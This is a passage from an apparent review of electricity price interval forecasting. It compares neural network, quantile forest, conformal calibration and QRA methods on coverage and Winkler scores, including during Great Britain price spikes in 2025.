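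### Price spikes in Great Britain

Agrawal and O'Sullivan examined coverage when prices are extreme. They forecast all 8,759 hourly day-ahead prices in Great Britain in 2025. Their models included a recurrent neural network that predicts quantiles and a quantile random forest, which derives its quantiles from past prices in similar conditions. They tried two ways to improve the network's 90% intervals. Conformal calibration corrected the lower and upper ends separately, based on errors from the previous 60 days. QRA combined the network with the forest and, in its largest version, with LEAR forecasts.

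| Method | Coverage, all hours | Average width (pounds) | Winkler score | Coverage, 149 hours below zero | Coverage, 52 hours above 200 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 87% | 12% |
| Neural network with conformal calibration | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | Not reported | 19% |
| Quantile random forest | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 70% | 71% |
| QRA of all three | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 81% | 65% |

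Conformal calibration brought overall coverage to exactly 90% and balanced the misses above and below the interval. But the intervals still covered only ten of the 52 prices above 200 pounds, up from six before calibration. The calibration pooled the errors of all hours, so it moved the ends of every interval by the same amount on a given day, and the average width grew by only 1.6 pounds, too little to reach a price several hundred pounds higher.

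The forest did much better on spikes because it takes its quantiles from past prices, including past spikes. QRA gave the forest more weight at the extreme quantiles and the network more weight in the middle. It covered most of the spikes, and its intervals were no wider on average.

The coverage figures for high prices should not be compared with 90%, because even a perfect forecaster would probably cover a smaller share of these hours. Choosing hours because their price turned out to be high favours those in which the price was above the interval. Even a perfect 90% interval with 5% of prices above it would have about 440 such misses a year, more than eight times the number of hours above 200 pounds. The methods can still be compared with each other because all of them are tested on the same 52 hours. These hours cluster in a few episodes, so they provide less evidence than 52 independent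 hours would. Agrawal and O'Sullivan acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise.

The study did not include normalised scores. A scale function based on expected demand minus wind and solar output might have widened the intervals in hours when spikes were likely, which a pooled correction cannot do.

### Forecaster or interval method

In most of these tests, the choice of forecaster affected the score far more than the choice of interval method:

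| Test | Same interval method, different forecasters | Same forecaster, different interval methods |
|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool, 90%, Winkler score | 9.4 to 11.2 | 9.4 to 11.1 |
| German intraday, 90%, Winkler score | 26.5 to 49.6 | 26.4 to 28.4 |
| GEFCom, 90%, Winkler score | 52.0 to 142.7 | 52.0 to 70.8 |
| Germany 2022, ranked probability score | 10.9 to 25.1 | 10.7 to 10.9 |
| Irish day-ahead, 80%, Winkler score | 30.4 to 64.2 | 29.8 to 32.8 |

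The middle column uses normalised conformal intervals for the first three rows, normal errors for Germany in 2022 and split conformal intervals for Ireland. The last column uses the best forecaster with that interval method and, for the first three rows, covers the four versions with absolute errors. The range for Germany in 2022 compares LEAR with a naive forecast, so the gap is larger than it would be between two serious models. Even so, a trader with a poor price model gains more from replacing it than from refining the intervals, except on Nord Pool, where the interval method mattered as much as the forecaster.

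Across the tests, coverage was too high when a calm period followed a volatile one, as with plain split conformal prediction in France in 2019, and too low when volatility had risen, as with the uncalibrated French models in late 2021. Combining methods or models also helped in Germany, Spain, France and Great Britain, and in the Irish day-ahead market. In Great Britain, part of the gain came from better forecasts, because the combination reduced the average error of the median forecast from 7.89 to 7.26 pounds. QRA and conformal calibration were therefore not compared using the same information there.

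Results conflict on whether QRA or conformal prediction is better. Kath and Ziel's normalised intervals beat QRA in two of three markets, but QRA had only eight weeks of training data. With longer calibration periods and identical point forecasts, Lipiecki and colleagues found that QRA did better than plain conformal prediction almost everywhere. In Ireland, conformal methods had better average scores than QRA in the day-ahead market and slightly worse ones in the balancing market. None of these studies compares normalised conformal prediction with QRA on the same point forecasts and equally long calibration periods, so the size of any advantage of normalised conformal prediction over QRA is unknown.
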